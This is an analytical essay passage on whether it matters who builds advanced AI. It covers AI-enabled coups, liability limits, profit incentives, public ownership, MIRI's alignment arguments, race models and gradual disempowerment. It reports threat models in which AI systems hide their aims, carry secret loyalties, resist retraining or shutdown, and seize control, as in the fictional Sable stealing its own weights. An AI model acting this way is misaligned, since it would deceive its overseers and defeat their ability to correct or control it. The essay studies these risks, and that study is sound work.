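Power centralisation ranked fourth in average severity, with 3.47 out of 5, but the three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the order means little. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

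These numbers show that worry about power is common among people who study AI risk, but they are poor evidence about coups. The category covered any concentration of power and resources through AI, including an unfair distribution of the benefits, so an expert could have rated it highly without thinking of a coup. The 95% interval for the 18% figure is also wide, running from about 12% to 25%, and easily includes the estimate for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. The study therefore gives little reason to rank power concentration above misalignment, or misalignment above power concentration.

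### Does the argument assume that the AI obeys?

The worry about who commands the AI would seem to apply only after researchers had solved misalignment, because a leader cannot seize power with a robot army he cannot control. Forethought replies that the AI only has to look obedient. A leader who wrongly believed that his systems were loyal might use them for a coup, which might succeed for a while. He would be less likely to try if the systems were obviously unreliable.

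Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, raised a good objection to this. If a company's leaders managed to give a system a secret loyalty, they would have shown that such a system can hide its aims, so they should wonder whether it was hiding aims of its own from them. Filan imagined a leader who was 95% sure that it wasn't. He said that leading an AI company is already a comfortable life, so a 5% chance of causing an AI takeover should put most people off.

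Davidson answered that the leader might have good evidence. The company could have better tests than anyone outside it, and a system that had learned to pass other people's tests would not necessarily pass the company's. He also expects people to be able to build a secret loyalty into a system well before a system could develop and hide aims without help. And if the company was going to release the system widely anyway, its leaders had presumably already accepted the risk of misalignment. Filan pointed out that a coup would require them to push their AI into the army faster than they otherwise would, which adds to that risk. Davidson had not considered this, and agreed that it offered some hope.

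How much hope there is depends on how worried the leaders are. The hacking incidents that Acemoglu discussed ought to worry them, because agents that break rules without being told to are unlikely to be reliable accomplices. But a person who badly wants power may not weigh a 5% risk to everyone else as carefully as Filan does.

Davidson thinks better alignment research would mostly determine whether the leader or the AI ends up in charge after a coup. It could also make coups more likely if everybody knew that alignment was solved, because plotters would then trust their AI systems.

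### Could a human coup help an AI take over?

Davidson argued that if the AI systems behind a coup were secretly misaligned, the leader would be "laying the groundwork for AI takeover". He would have put AI in charge of the weapons and dismissed the people who might have refused orders or noticed that something was wrong. The systems could then remove him.

So the leader's character can matter even when nobody is good at controlling AI. The formula in the first section used the same *d*, the chance that a disobedient system causes a catastrophe, for every controller. But a person who is trying to seize power will probably give the system more weapons and fewer supervisors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *a*, the chance that the system obeys, is 0.05, and let *m* be the chance that the controller wants a catastrophe. With a cautious controller, *d* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.01, so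 the risk is about 48%. With an ambitious one, *d* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.2, so the risk is 77%, and almost all of the increase comes from *d*. The effect disappears if a disobedient system would be certain to cause a catastrophe under any controller. Otherwise, anyone worried about AI takeover has another reason to care who is in command.

### Would competition prevent it?

Weapons manufacturers already supply everything an army would need for a coup, but Davidson could not think of a manufacturer that had staged one. He gave two reasons on the AXRP podcast. First, the weapons need soldiers to operate them, and soldiers are loyal to the state. Second, no single company supplies the whole army, so several would have to conspire. AI could remove the need for soldiers, but it would remove the second obstacle only if one or a few developers ended up far ahead of the rest.

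Competition between developers therefore offers real but incomplete protection, and Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single leading project. Rival systems could check one another, and an army could buy from several companies. Rapid diffusion also offers partial protection, because a capability is less of an advantage once competitors and open-weight developers have it too.

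Competition does little to stop a head of state whose army runs on loyal AI systems. The government owns the robots, so nobody else can install different software on them, however good it is. Competition would help more against a company trying to seize power, but only if its rivals stayed close behind. Forethought thinks the leading company's AI could do more military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in ten years. If so, a lead of a few months could be decisive, but if progress is slower, rivals would probably have time to catch up. Even if a thousand organisations had the same model weights, one of them could have enough computing power to run far more copies than all the others together.

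Exclusive access can also arise for good reasons. In 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, was too dangerous to release publicly. It limited access to its own staff, a few customers and partners such as Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, who were to use it for defence. That was probably a sensible precaution, and other developers are likely to catch up. But in the meantime one private company decided who could use a strategically important capability.

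### Would rule by a few people be better than rule by an AI?

Davidson told AXRP that he would rank coups second to AI takeover in importance, but he thought extra effort on coups would do more good at the time because fewer people were working on them. He ranked both above terrorism with AI-designed diseases because hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, while many people want power and some of them will already control advanced AI.

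He left open whether a takeover by people would be better than one by AI, saying it depended on philosophical considerations. Human rulers need food and air, and most would want other people around, so humanity would probably survive them. They might also become more generous once nobody threatened them. A misaligned AI might have no use for people. But somebody who seizes a country by force is likely to be more ruthless than the average person, and people can be cruel out of spite or for pleasure, while an AI with strange aims might be indifferent to people and leave some of them alone. A human takeover seems more likely than not to be less bad, mainly because extinction is less likely, but a sadistic ruler could be worse than an AI takeover.

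In the past, even terrible rulers grew old or lost the support of the people around them. Forethought warns that AI might also remove these limits by continuing to pursue a ruler's goals indefinitely. Rule by a human who commands AI could therefore be worse than past dictatorships suggest.

The comparison matters because some measures reduce one danger and increase the other. Merging the leading AI projects into one, for example, could end the race between them and make it easier to protect the model weights, but it would also put a few people in charge of all the leading AI. A merger that cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 6% but raised the chance of a human takeover from 5% to 13% would be worth doing only if a human takeover were less than half as bad as an AI takeover. Forethought recommends against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. With numbers like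 these, that advice would be right for anyone who thinks permanent rule by a few people is nearly as bad as rule by a misaligned AI.

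## The view that the danger lies in what owners are rewarded for

The head of an AI company can run it dangerously without wanting power. Even if she is honest and would be horrified to cause a disaster, she has to decide how many months to test a new model before releasing it. Each month of testing loses the company sales, while most of the harm it might prevent would fall on other people. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people other than those making the decision.

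Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, applied the idea to AI in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He argued that a company gains from its spending on more capable AI, while its spending on safety mostly benefits others, including competitors and people not yet born. Future generations have the most to lose from extinction, but they cannot vote, sue or buy insurance. Markets therefore produce too little safety even when every company behaves sensibly by its own standards. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that developers collect the gains from frontier models but do not count the cost of a possible catastrophe when they decide to scale up or release a model.

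The usual legal remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. If a developer expected to pay for all the damage its systems did, it would have the right incentive to prevent that damage, but no developer can pay more than it has.

### Why liability stops working for very large harms

The legal economist Steven Shavell set out the problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to fear a court judgment of $100,000 than one of $30,000, since either would take everything. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it could lose only the $100 million. Once it had built the plant, it might also spend too little on safety.

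In Shavell's model, an owner spends *x* on care. Spending more lowers *p*(*x*), the probability of an accident. If an accident would do harm *L*, the best choice of *x* for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. An owner who can lose at most *B*, which is less than *L*, and who cares only about the average cost, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*B* instead.

Suppose that a disaster would cost 1,000 and that its probability is 0.1/(1 + *x*), so it is 10% if the owner takes no care. These numbers are invented, but they show how the incentive works. The owner minimises:

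*x* + 0.1*B*/(1 + *x*)

The first term rises with care and the second falls. The total is lowest when one more unit of care would save exactly one unit of expected loss, which means that the derivative is zero:

1 − 0.1*B*/(1 + *x*)² = 0, so *x* = √(0.1*B*) − 1

Now compare an owner who would bear the whole loss, a state that would bear 250 and a firm that could lose only 40.

| Owner | Loss it bears | Care it chooses | Remaining risk | Its own expected cost | Society's expected cost |
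| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bears everything | 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 19 | 19 |
| State | 250 | 4 | 2% | 9 | 24 |
| Firm | 40 | 1 | 5% | 3 | 51 |

The firm hasn't made a mistake, because another 8 units of care would save it only 1.6 in expected damage, though they would save society 40. In this example, an owner halves the risk only when it has four times as much to lose, and an owner with 10 or less to lose takes no care.

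The same gap affects the decision to start. If the project were worth 10 to its owner, an owner who bears the full cost would not start it, because the expected cost is 19, but the state and the firm would both go ahead. Going ahead isn't always bad, since a useful AI system may benefit many people besides its owner, and the example leaves those benefits out.

The example also assumes that spending on safety lowers the probability of harm. If the probability stayed at 10% whatever anyone spent, all three owners would spend nothing and impose the same risk. They would differ only over whether to go ahead. The first owner would do so only if the project were worth more than 100 to it, the state only if it were worth more than 25, and the firm only if it were worth more than 4. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe can therefore reject the comparison of safety spending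 and still care which owners would be willing to stop.

Shavell points out that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where an owner who has taken proper care owes nothing. In the example, any owner with more than 250 at stake would then choose the full 9 units, because that would cost less than running the risk, but the firm would still choose 1 unit. A court would also have to know what proper care was, which is difficult when developers are still working out how to test their own systems.

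*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses a case in which limited assets instead lead to too much care. Victims can't recover money that a firm has already spent on safety, so bankruptcy in effect subsidises that spending. The effect is tiny here. If the firm paid for care out of the 40 it stood to lose, it would choose about 1.02 instead of 1.

### How much an AI company could lose

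Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but that many start-ups would go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they might raise the money from investors.

Those estimates are already out of date for Anthropic. The company had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to thezvi, so it could pay $20 billion without borrowing. Insurance adds little to such sums. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter said the figure was much lower. Private insurers together could cover a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, according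 to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), but a disaster such as a collapse of critical infrastructure would be almost uninsurable.

Leigh mentions that COVID-19 caused economic losses in the trillions. If an AI disaster cost $5 trillion, Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would cover less than 3% of it. Its shareholders would also lose their shares, which were worth around $1.5 trillion, or 30% of the damage, when the company listed in November 2026, according to WGCU. The fall in the share price would probably be a stronger deterrent to a disaster of that size than anything a court could collect. But both losses would be far smaller than the harm from a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. The Institute for Law & AI adds that there might be no functioning courts to award damages after the worst catastrophes.

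Trout came to doubt that limited ability to pay was the industry's main problem. Shavell's model counts a company's present assets but ignores its future profits. Trout also guessed that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He was more worried about the race for customers, overconfident founders, and safety research that one company pays for and its rivals can use. Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours making developers buy cover for catastrophes, but this part of his argument seems right, because executives who are convinced that a disaster won't happen will not worry much about who would pay for it.

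Owners would die in an extinction too, which gives them a powerful reason to be careful. But a founder who hoped for great wealth, or for a cure for a disease he had, might accept a small risk of extinction on behalf of eight billion people who had not agreed to it. The shared loss also deters him less if a rival might cause the disaster anyway. In the two-developer model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this loss cancels out of the leading developer's decision, because the leader suffers it whichever developer releases an unsafe system. A penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out, so it makes the leader wait until the system is worth more.

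### The critique of profit-driven AI

Many critics of the industry care less about unpaid damages than about how companies make money. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known version of this view in 2021, when he told the podcaster Ezra Klein that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". Downes.ca's *Ted Chiang* quotes him as saying that people mainly fear how capitalism will use technology against them. He later told the Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, that capitalism aims to turn the whole world into a "widget factory" and that AI is a powerful tool for doing it.

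*Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant in a medical practice. The assistant could give a doctor more time to listen to patients and explain things to them, or the practice's managers could use the same software to give her five times as many patients and fire four of her colleagues.

In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick gives a reason to expect the second result. Payroll is one of the largest expenses for most employers, so they will pay more for a system that replaces staff than for one that helps them. He describes a technology company whose shares rose nearly 25% after its chief executive laid off 40% of the employees and cited AI as the reason. This is only one example, and Butterick is a lawyer in several lawsuits against AI companies, but other executives will have noticed the share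 price. The writer Cory Doctorow worries about the workers who remain. He uses the term "reverse centaur" for a person directed by a machine, as algorithms direct workers at Uber and Amazon, according to Salon (2026).

The pursuit of profit can also affect how a model behaves. Schneier on Security argues that developers have made good progress on failures that make AI harder to sell, such as trouble using the web or email, but much less on flattery and false confidence. Users tend to like a model that agrees with them and sounds competent, so a company that trains its models to please users may make the models less truthful.

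All this supports Chiang fairly well on jobs and everyday products. It supports less well the idea that fears of an AI catastrophe are really about capitalism, because a charity could also train a system badly and lose control of it. Commercial pressure adds to the risk of catastrophe mostly as it does in the worked example, by leading an owner to spend too little on precautions.

The size of that shortfall is hard to tell. Anthropic said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In its prospectus, the company described the returns on safety work as unclear and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. Nobody knows what the right percentage would be, and safety research needs more than computing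 power, even though 6% sounds low for a company that warns of existential risk.

### Owners who do not work for profit

If profit distorts these decisions, one response is to give them to people who do not profit. This could reduce what the people in charge gain by going ahead, or make them take more of the harm into account.

Members of a nonprofit board do not get richer when a model comes out early, so they have less reason to hurry. But they also lose no money if it goes wrong, so their caution has to come from conscience, legal duties or concern for their reputations.

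A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic is a compromise, because its shareholders still expect a return. The company chose this form to keep short-term profit from affecting safety, according to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that the company was already planning in 2023 to hand control of its board to people who would gain little from its success. But the founders and employees can together overrule the trust set up under this plan, so the arrangement still relies heavily on what they want.

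Public ownership mainly makes the owner count more of the harm. After a disaster, a government has to pay for hospitals and repairs, loses tax revenue and faces angry voters, so the state in the example bears 250 and the firm only 40. The state still doesn't bear the full 1,000, because some of the victims would be foreigners or people in the future. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture similarly points out that each government can hope another will pay for safeguards.

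Schneier on Security describes Switzerland as the best example of public development. Its public universities, funding agencies and supercomputing centres built a model called Apertus, using licensed data, existing public computers and hydropower. This shows that a public body can build a useful model without the usual commercial incentives. But Apertus is not a frontier model, so its developers have not had to decide whether to release a model that might cause a catastrophe.

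A public project might also change how companies behave. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between safety and speed, which helps them finish first. It finds that adding a cautious public developer makes society better off in some circumstances. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project could offer a safer route to advanced AI and encourage private competitors to take more care. The model assumes that the government would put safety first and does not examine whether it would.

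### The case for trusting companies at least as much as governments

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that business customers want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If so, some safety work pays for itself. Lawsuits are another threat. In November 2025, seven families sued frontier developers, claiming that chatbots had caused psychosis and encouraged suicide, as Reti and Weil (2026) recount in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. Anthropic also warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's model could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

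These pressures are strongest when the victim is a customer. A business that loses data because of a faulty AI agent can complain, sue or switch to a competitor. Someone who dies in an epidemic started with an AI model's help may never have bought anything from the developer. Trout therefore expects markets to do much more to prevent ordinary product accidents than to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customers can also reward the wrong thing, as when they prefer a model that flatters them. An accident that damages the whole industry's reputation creates another externality, because the company responsible bears only part of the damage.

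The reply is more convincing as a criticism of governments. The state in the example has 250 at stake, but officials make its decisions, and an official would not personally bear that loss. He might lose his job, or keep it if the project is secret and nobody finds out who approved the release. If he had only 40 to lose, he would choose the same 1 unit of care as the firm. He may also have a lot to gain from going ahead, such as prestige or an advantage over a military rival.

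Courts are a weaker check on a government than on a company. Citizens often cannot sue a government without its consent, and secrecy can keep them from getting the evidence they need. Elections do not fully make up for this because, as Leigh notes, voters rarely reward a government for preventing a disaster they never saw. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government project without enough caution and security could harm national security, and that would defeat the project's purpose.

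Nationalising a developer could replace executives who fear a falling share price with officials who fear falling behind another country. That would improve the incentives only if the officials had more to lose from a disaster than the executives did, or cared more about the people it would hurt.

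## The view that it does not matter who builds it

An honest company, a reckless one and an army could all cause the same disaster if none of them could choose what its AI system would try to do. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this is the situation today. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than every human at almost every mental task. They say that everyone will die if anyone builds it with anything like current techniques.

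Another argument for a similar conclusion is that developers could make a safe system if they took enough time, but a competitor would then beat them. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other.

### Why good intentions might not carry over into the system

Nobody writes the rules that a modern AI system follows. Training starts with billions of random weights and adjusts each one slightly, billions of times, until the system reliably gives good answers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant, which a gardener can do without knowing much about DNA, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Engineers can look at every weight in the finished system, but they cannot tell from them how it will behave in new situations.

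The next step in the argument is that training rewards behaviour but does not determine what produces it. Evolution favoured people who found energy-rich food, but it did this by giving them a taste for sugar. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no calories. Similarly, a system trained to win people's approval might find, once it had more power, that drugging them worked better than helping them.

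MIRI's *The Problem*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both reviewed, divides the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment means picking the right goal for a system, and inner alignment means getting any particular goal into it. On this view, who owns the system makes no difference if nobody can solve inner alignment. A kind owner might pick human flourishing as the goal and a dictator his own glory, but if neither can install that goal, both will get something else. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest."

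A strange goal would not matter much in a weak system. But MIRI expects a system that is good at long, difficult tasks to also be good at getting around obstacles, and people who might retrain it or switch it off are obstacles to almost any goal. It would not need to hate anyone or fear death. The chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, and a superintelligence could take people's land and energy for a similar reason.

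Developers normally deal with bad behaviour by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail at the most important moment, because a test on a system that cannot take over does not show what it will do once it can. MIRI compares such tests to watching someone play a board game to judge whether they would abuse power. If the system passes the tests and then takes over, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

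They also expect the system to win. MIRI imagines it as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. The conclusion about owners depends on this expectation, because *d*, the chance in the first section's formula that a disobedient system causes a catastrophe, has to be near one whoever is in charge.

MIRI concludes that it makes no difference whether a company or an army builds superintelligence, or whether it is built in a democracy or a dictatorship. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon. They accept that a safe method may exist in principle. If somebody found one, the developer could choose the system's goal, and it would matter a great deal who the developer was.

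### Could developers learn as they go?

An obvious weakness of the analogy with evolution is that no engineers could pause evolution, test the results and change course, as Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He thinks the best reason for optimism is that developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI capable of solving the safety problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. They accept that weaker systems could help researchers see what is going on inside a model, but say that finding a problem this way would not fix it.

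Kraus also questions whether there will be a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to take over. If AI improves gradually, methods that worked on one generation might need only small changes for the next.

The same disagreement appears in the comments on *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong. One defender of the argument compared AI to a dragon that someone is raising in a city. However slowly it grows, there will be a first day when it could burn the city down, and everything its owner knows about it will come from before that day. A critic agreed that this involves some risk but said it does not show that the owner's methods will probably fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia even if nobody has tried it there. The critic accepted that the situation is much worse if the AI is hiding its intentions, because it would then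 behave well until it could win.

The defender answered that many things would change at once. If there were two dozen, researchers might see early signs of half and foresee some of the others, but the defender doubted that even two thirds of their solutions would work the first time.

The outcome depends heavily on that fraction, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 24 solutions each have an independent two-thirds chance of working, and a single failure is fatal, all 24 will work about once in 17,000 attempts. If the chance is 95%, they will all work 29% of the time, and if it is 99%, they will all work 79% of the time. A developer that improved its methods from 95% to 99% would therefore be far safer than its rivals, while one that improved from 60% to 67% would still almost certainly fail. The claim that it does not matter who builds superintelligence is true only if everyone's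 methods are poor and nearly every mistake is fatal. The dragon analogy supports the idea that there is a first real test, but it gives little evidence of how likely anyone is to pass.

### Would a disobedient system be sure to win?

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts that nobody can reliably give a system human values, but disputes the last step of the argument, that such a system would overpower humanity. It argues that even a superhuman scientist would need slow experiments to understand a living cell or a war, and that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. People could also ask other AI systems for help, just as someone playing chess against a computer can avoid a humiliating defeat by running a second copy of the program and following its advice.

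Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to control the other systems either, so the systems might cooperate with each other and leave people out. Such cooperation would defeat the chess player's trick, but their reply depends on every developer having failed at alignment. If even a few had partly succeeded, having several owners with separately trained systems could be useful.

An owner could also make a takeover harder. In the book's fictional account, a system called Sable steals its own weights and starts a pandemic. Kraus notes that its developer does no real safety testing, and that a more cautious developer might have taken it as a warning when Sable began to think in a language nobody could read. Better security at the company could also have stopped Sable from copying itself. Such precautions don't guarantee safety against a system much cleverer than the people guarding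 it, but they make it doubtful that *d* is the same for every owner, at least for systems that are only somewhat better than people.

### Would a more careful developer do better?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the care developers take over safety could matter a lot. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort on safety. His estimates fall between these for a leading company that spends a lead of two to nine months on safety, and for a company where a small safety team gets little support from its leaders.

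These are one person's guesses, and much of the range reflects what governments do rather than who owns the developer. But the difference between the two companies is largely due to their leaders. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* also assumes a "Responsible Leader" in one of its scenarios, meaning that the leading company would make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

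Yudkowsky and Soares answer by comparing AI development to the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Physicists understood the reactor in theory, and its operators had safety manuals but neglected them. More careful operators could have followed the manuals, but a careful AI developer has none to follow, because nobody understands the system well enough to write one. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would help, because whoever ran it would have to recognise the few experts able to reject bad proposals among many people with strong incentives to oversell their own.

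This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a developer's character alone, but it is less convincing about whether a developer's willingness to wait matters. MIRI thinks several generations of research might solve the problem, so a developer willing to wait that long would be safer than one who was not. The disagreement is then about whether one developer's waiting would achieve anything.

### Can an owner decide to stop?

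An owner who cannot make a system safe can still decline to build it. MIRI accepts this but argues that if cautious projects stop, incautious ones will continue, so it wants governments to halt this kind of development worldwide.

Anthropic's experience gives the reply some support. The company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped the promise in February 2026. One executive told TIME that making such commitments alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports.

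Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. It often could not tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, because the tests were not good enough. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped, and it thought some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a company to implement alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

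So a company that had planned to stop under certain conditions decided, partly because of its rivals, not to commit to stopping. It might still be able to stop if its lead were large enough, since a developer far ahead of the others could pause for a while and stay in front. If the lead were small, a pause would mostly affect who came first. The best-known model of an AI race is based mainly on the size of the lead and how much the leader minds losing it.

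### A race that nobody can afford to run safely

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

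A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between them. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its closest rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. The rival would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *D* to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival. The rival has no reason to overtake as long as:

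*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which means that *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it goes above *D*/*e*, a rival who is willing to take more risk will beat it. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses:

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*)

The risk of disaster is 1 − min(1, *D*/*e*). With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Hostility, *e* | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Value to the rival of staying behind | Value to the rival of overtaking |
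| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match because the leader takes as much care as it can without making it worthwhile for the rival to overtake.

The formula has no term for the leader's character. A charity and an arms manufacturer with the same lead and the same hostility would take the same risk. But hostility depends on who the owners are and how they get on. Suppose a company leads by 0.2 and its hostility towards its closest rival, a foreign company, is 0.4. If both governments then nationalised their developers and each saw the other's success as no better than a disaster, hostility would rise to 1 and the risk would go from 50% to 80%, even if the new managers were as conscientious as the old ones. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "friendly teams make friendly AIs", and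 recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

The number of teams matters too. Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all the leads that might arise. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and hostility is 1, the average is 42% with two teams and 67% with five. Halving the hostility between the two teams lowers their average to 23%. The model therefore supports a narrower claim than this section's title. Replacing one owner with another who has the same lead and rivals does not change the risk, but reducing the number of owners or making them less hostile can lower it a lot.

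Surprisingly, if the two teams with a hostility of 1 knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk in the same example would fall from 42% to zero. A team that cut its precautions would not know whether it needed to, and its better chance of winning would not outweigh the added danger.

In the race model, any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to give up enough speed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that no developer can achieve that safety at present, even by slowing down, and that two developers on the best of terms would therefore still cause a disaster. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are too pessimistic about the technical problem could still worry about the race.

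### How well the race model fits real competitors

Even a very large danger may not make everyone slow down. Ordinary investment theory says that rivals should wait when a mistake would be very costly, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes, but the theory assumes that a company can lose no more than it invested. A catastrophe that hits everyone deters the leader much less, as the previous section explained. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

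*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their attitudes to risk did not by themselves explain what they chose. Playing a game is very different from running a company, but the result fits the idea that a person's position in a race affects how careful they are.

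Competition between firms does not always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and face a risk of disaster once the leading system gets ahead of what safety research can handle. In one possible outcome, the firm behind always races, while the leader goes a certain distance past the safe point and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for something similar in September 2026 under the name "pacing the frontier". But the firms in the model can also get stuck in a race, even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI's maximum speed of progress.

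*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on what decides between the two outcomes. They find that firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. This is compatible with the earlier result that ignorance makes a race safer, because that result concerns teams that choose their precautions once. Such teams may be calmer if they cannot see how close their rivals are, whereas firms trying to keep to an arrangement over several years need to see whether the other side is cheating. Armstrong and colleagues had themselves warned that secrecy could make it harder to build trust.

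### If the systems did what their owners wanted

Even developers who solved alignment and stopped racing might not be able to prevent a bad outcome. Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that an obedient superintelligence would still speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies, because curing diseases takes much the same knowledge as causing them. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would not react. Nielsen worries that AI will uncover many more such surprises, faster than societies can prepare for them.

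Nielsen expects that even if a responsible owner refuses to help customers make weapons, other organisations will build versions without those limits. He cites research in which a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open-weight model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. He compares making one AI system safe to trying to protect a city from fire by making matches safe, when the city's protection comes from its building materials, alarms and fire brigade. But his argument leaves owners more influence than the comparison suggests, because a developer that keeps its weights secret denies others the chance to retrain its model cheaply, at least until somebody else builds a similar one.

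*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a rogue system, a coup or an accident. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies have to pay people and sell them things, and governments have to keep them productive enough to pay taxes. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century.

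If AI does most of the work, these pressures weaken. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions will lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI systems make them. Workers then earn less, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. Governments might neglect citizens whose taxes they no longer need, as Forethought also warned. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This could all happen even if every manager and official were decent and every AI system followed its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They also say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

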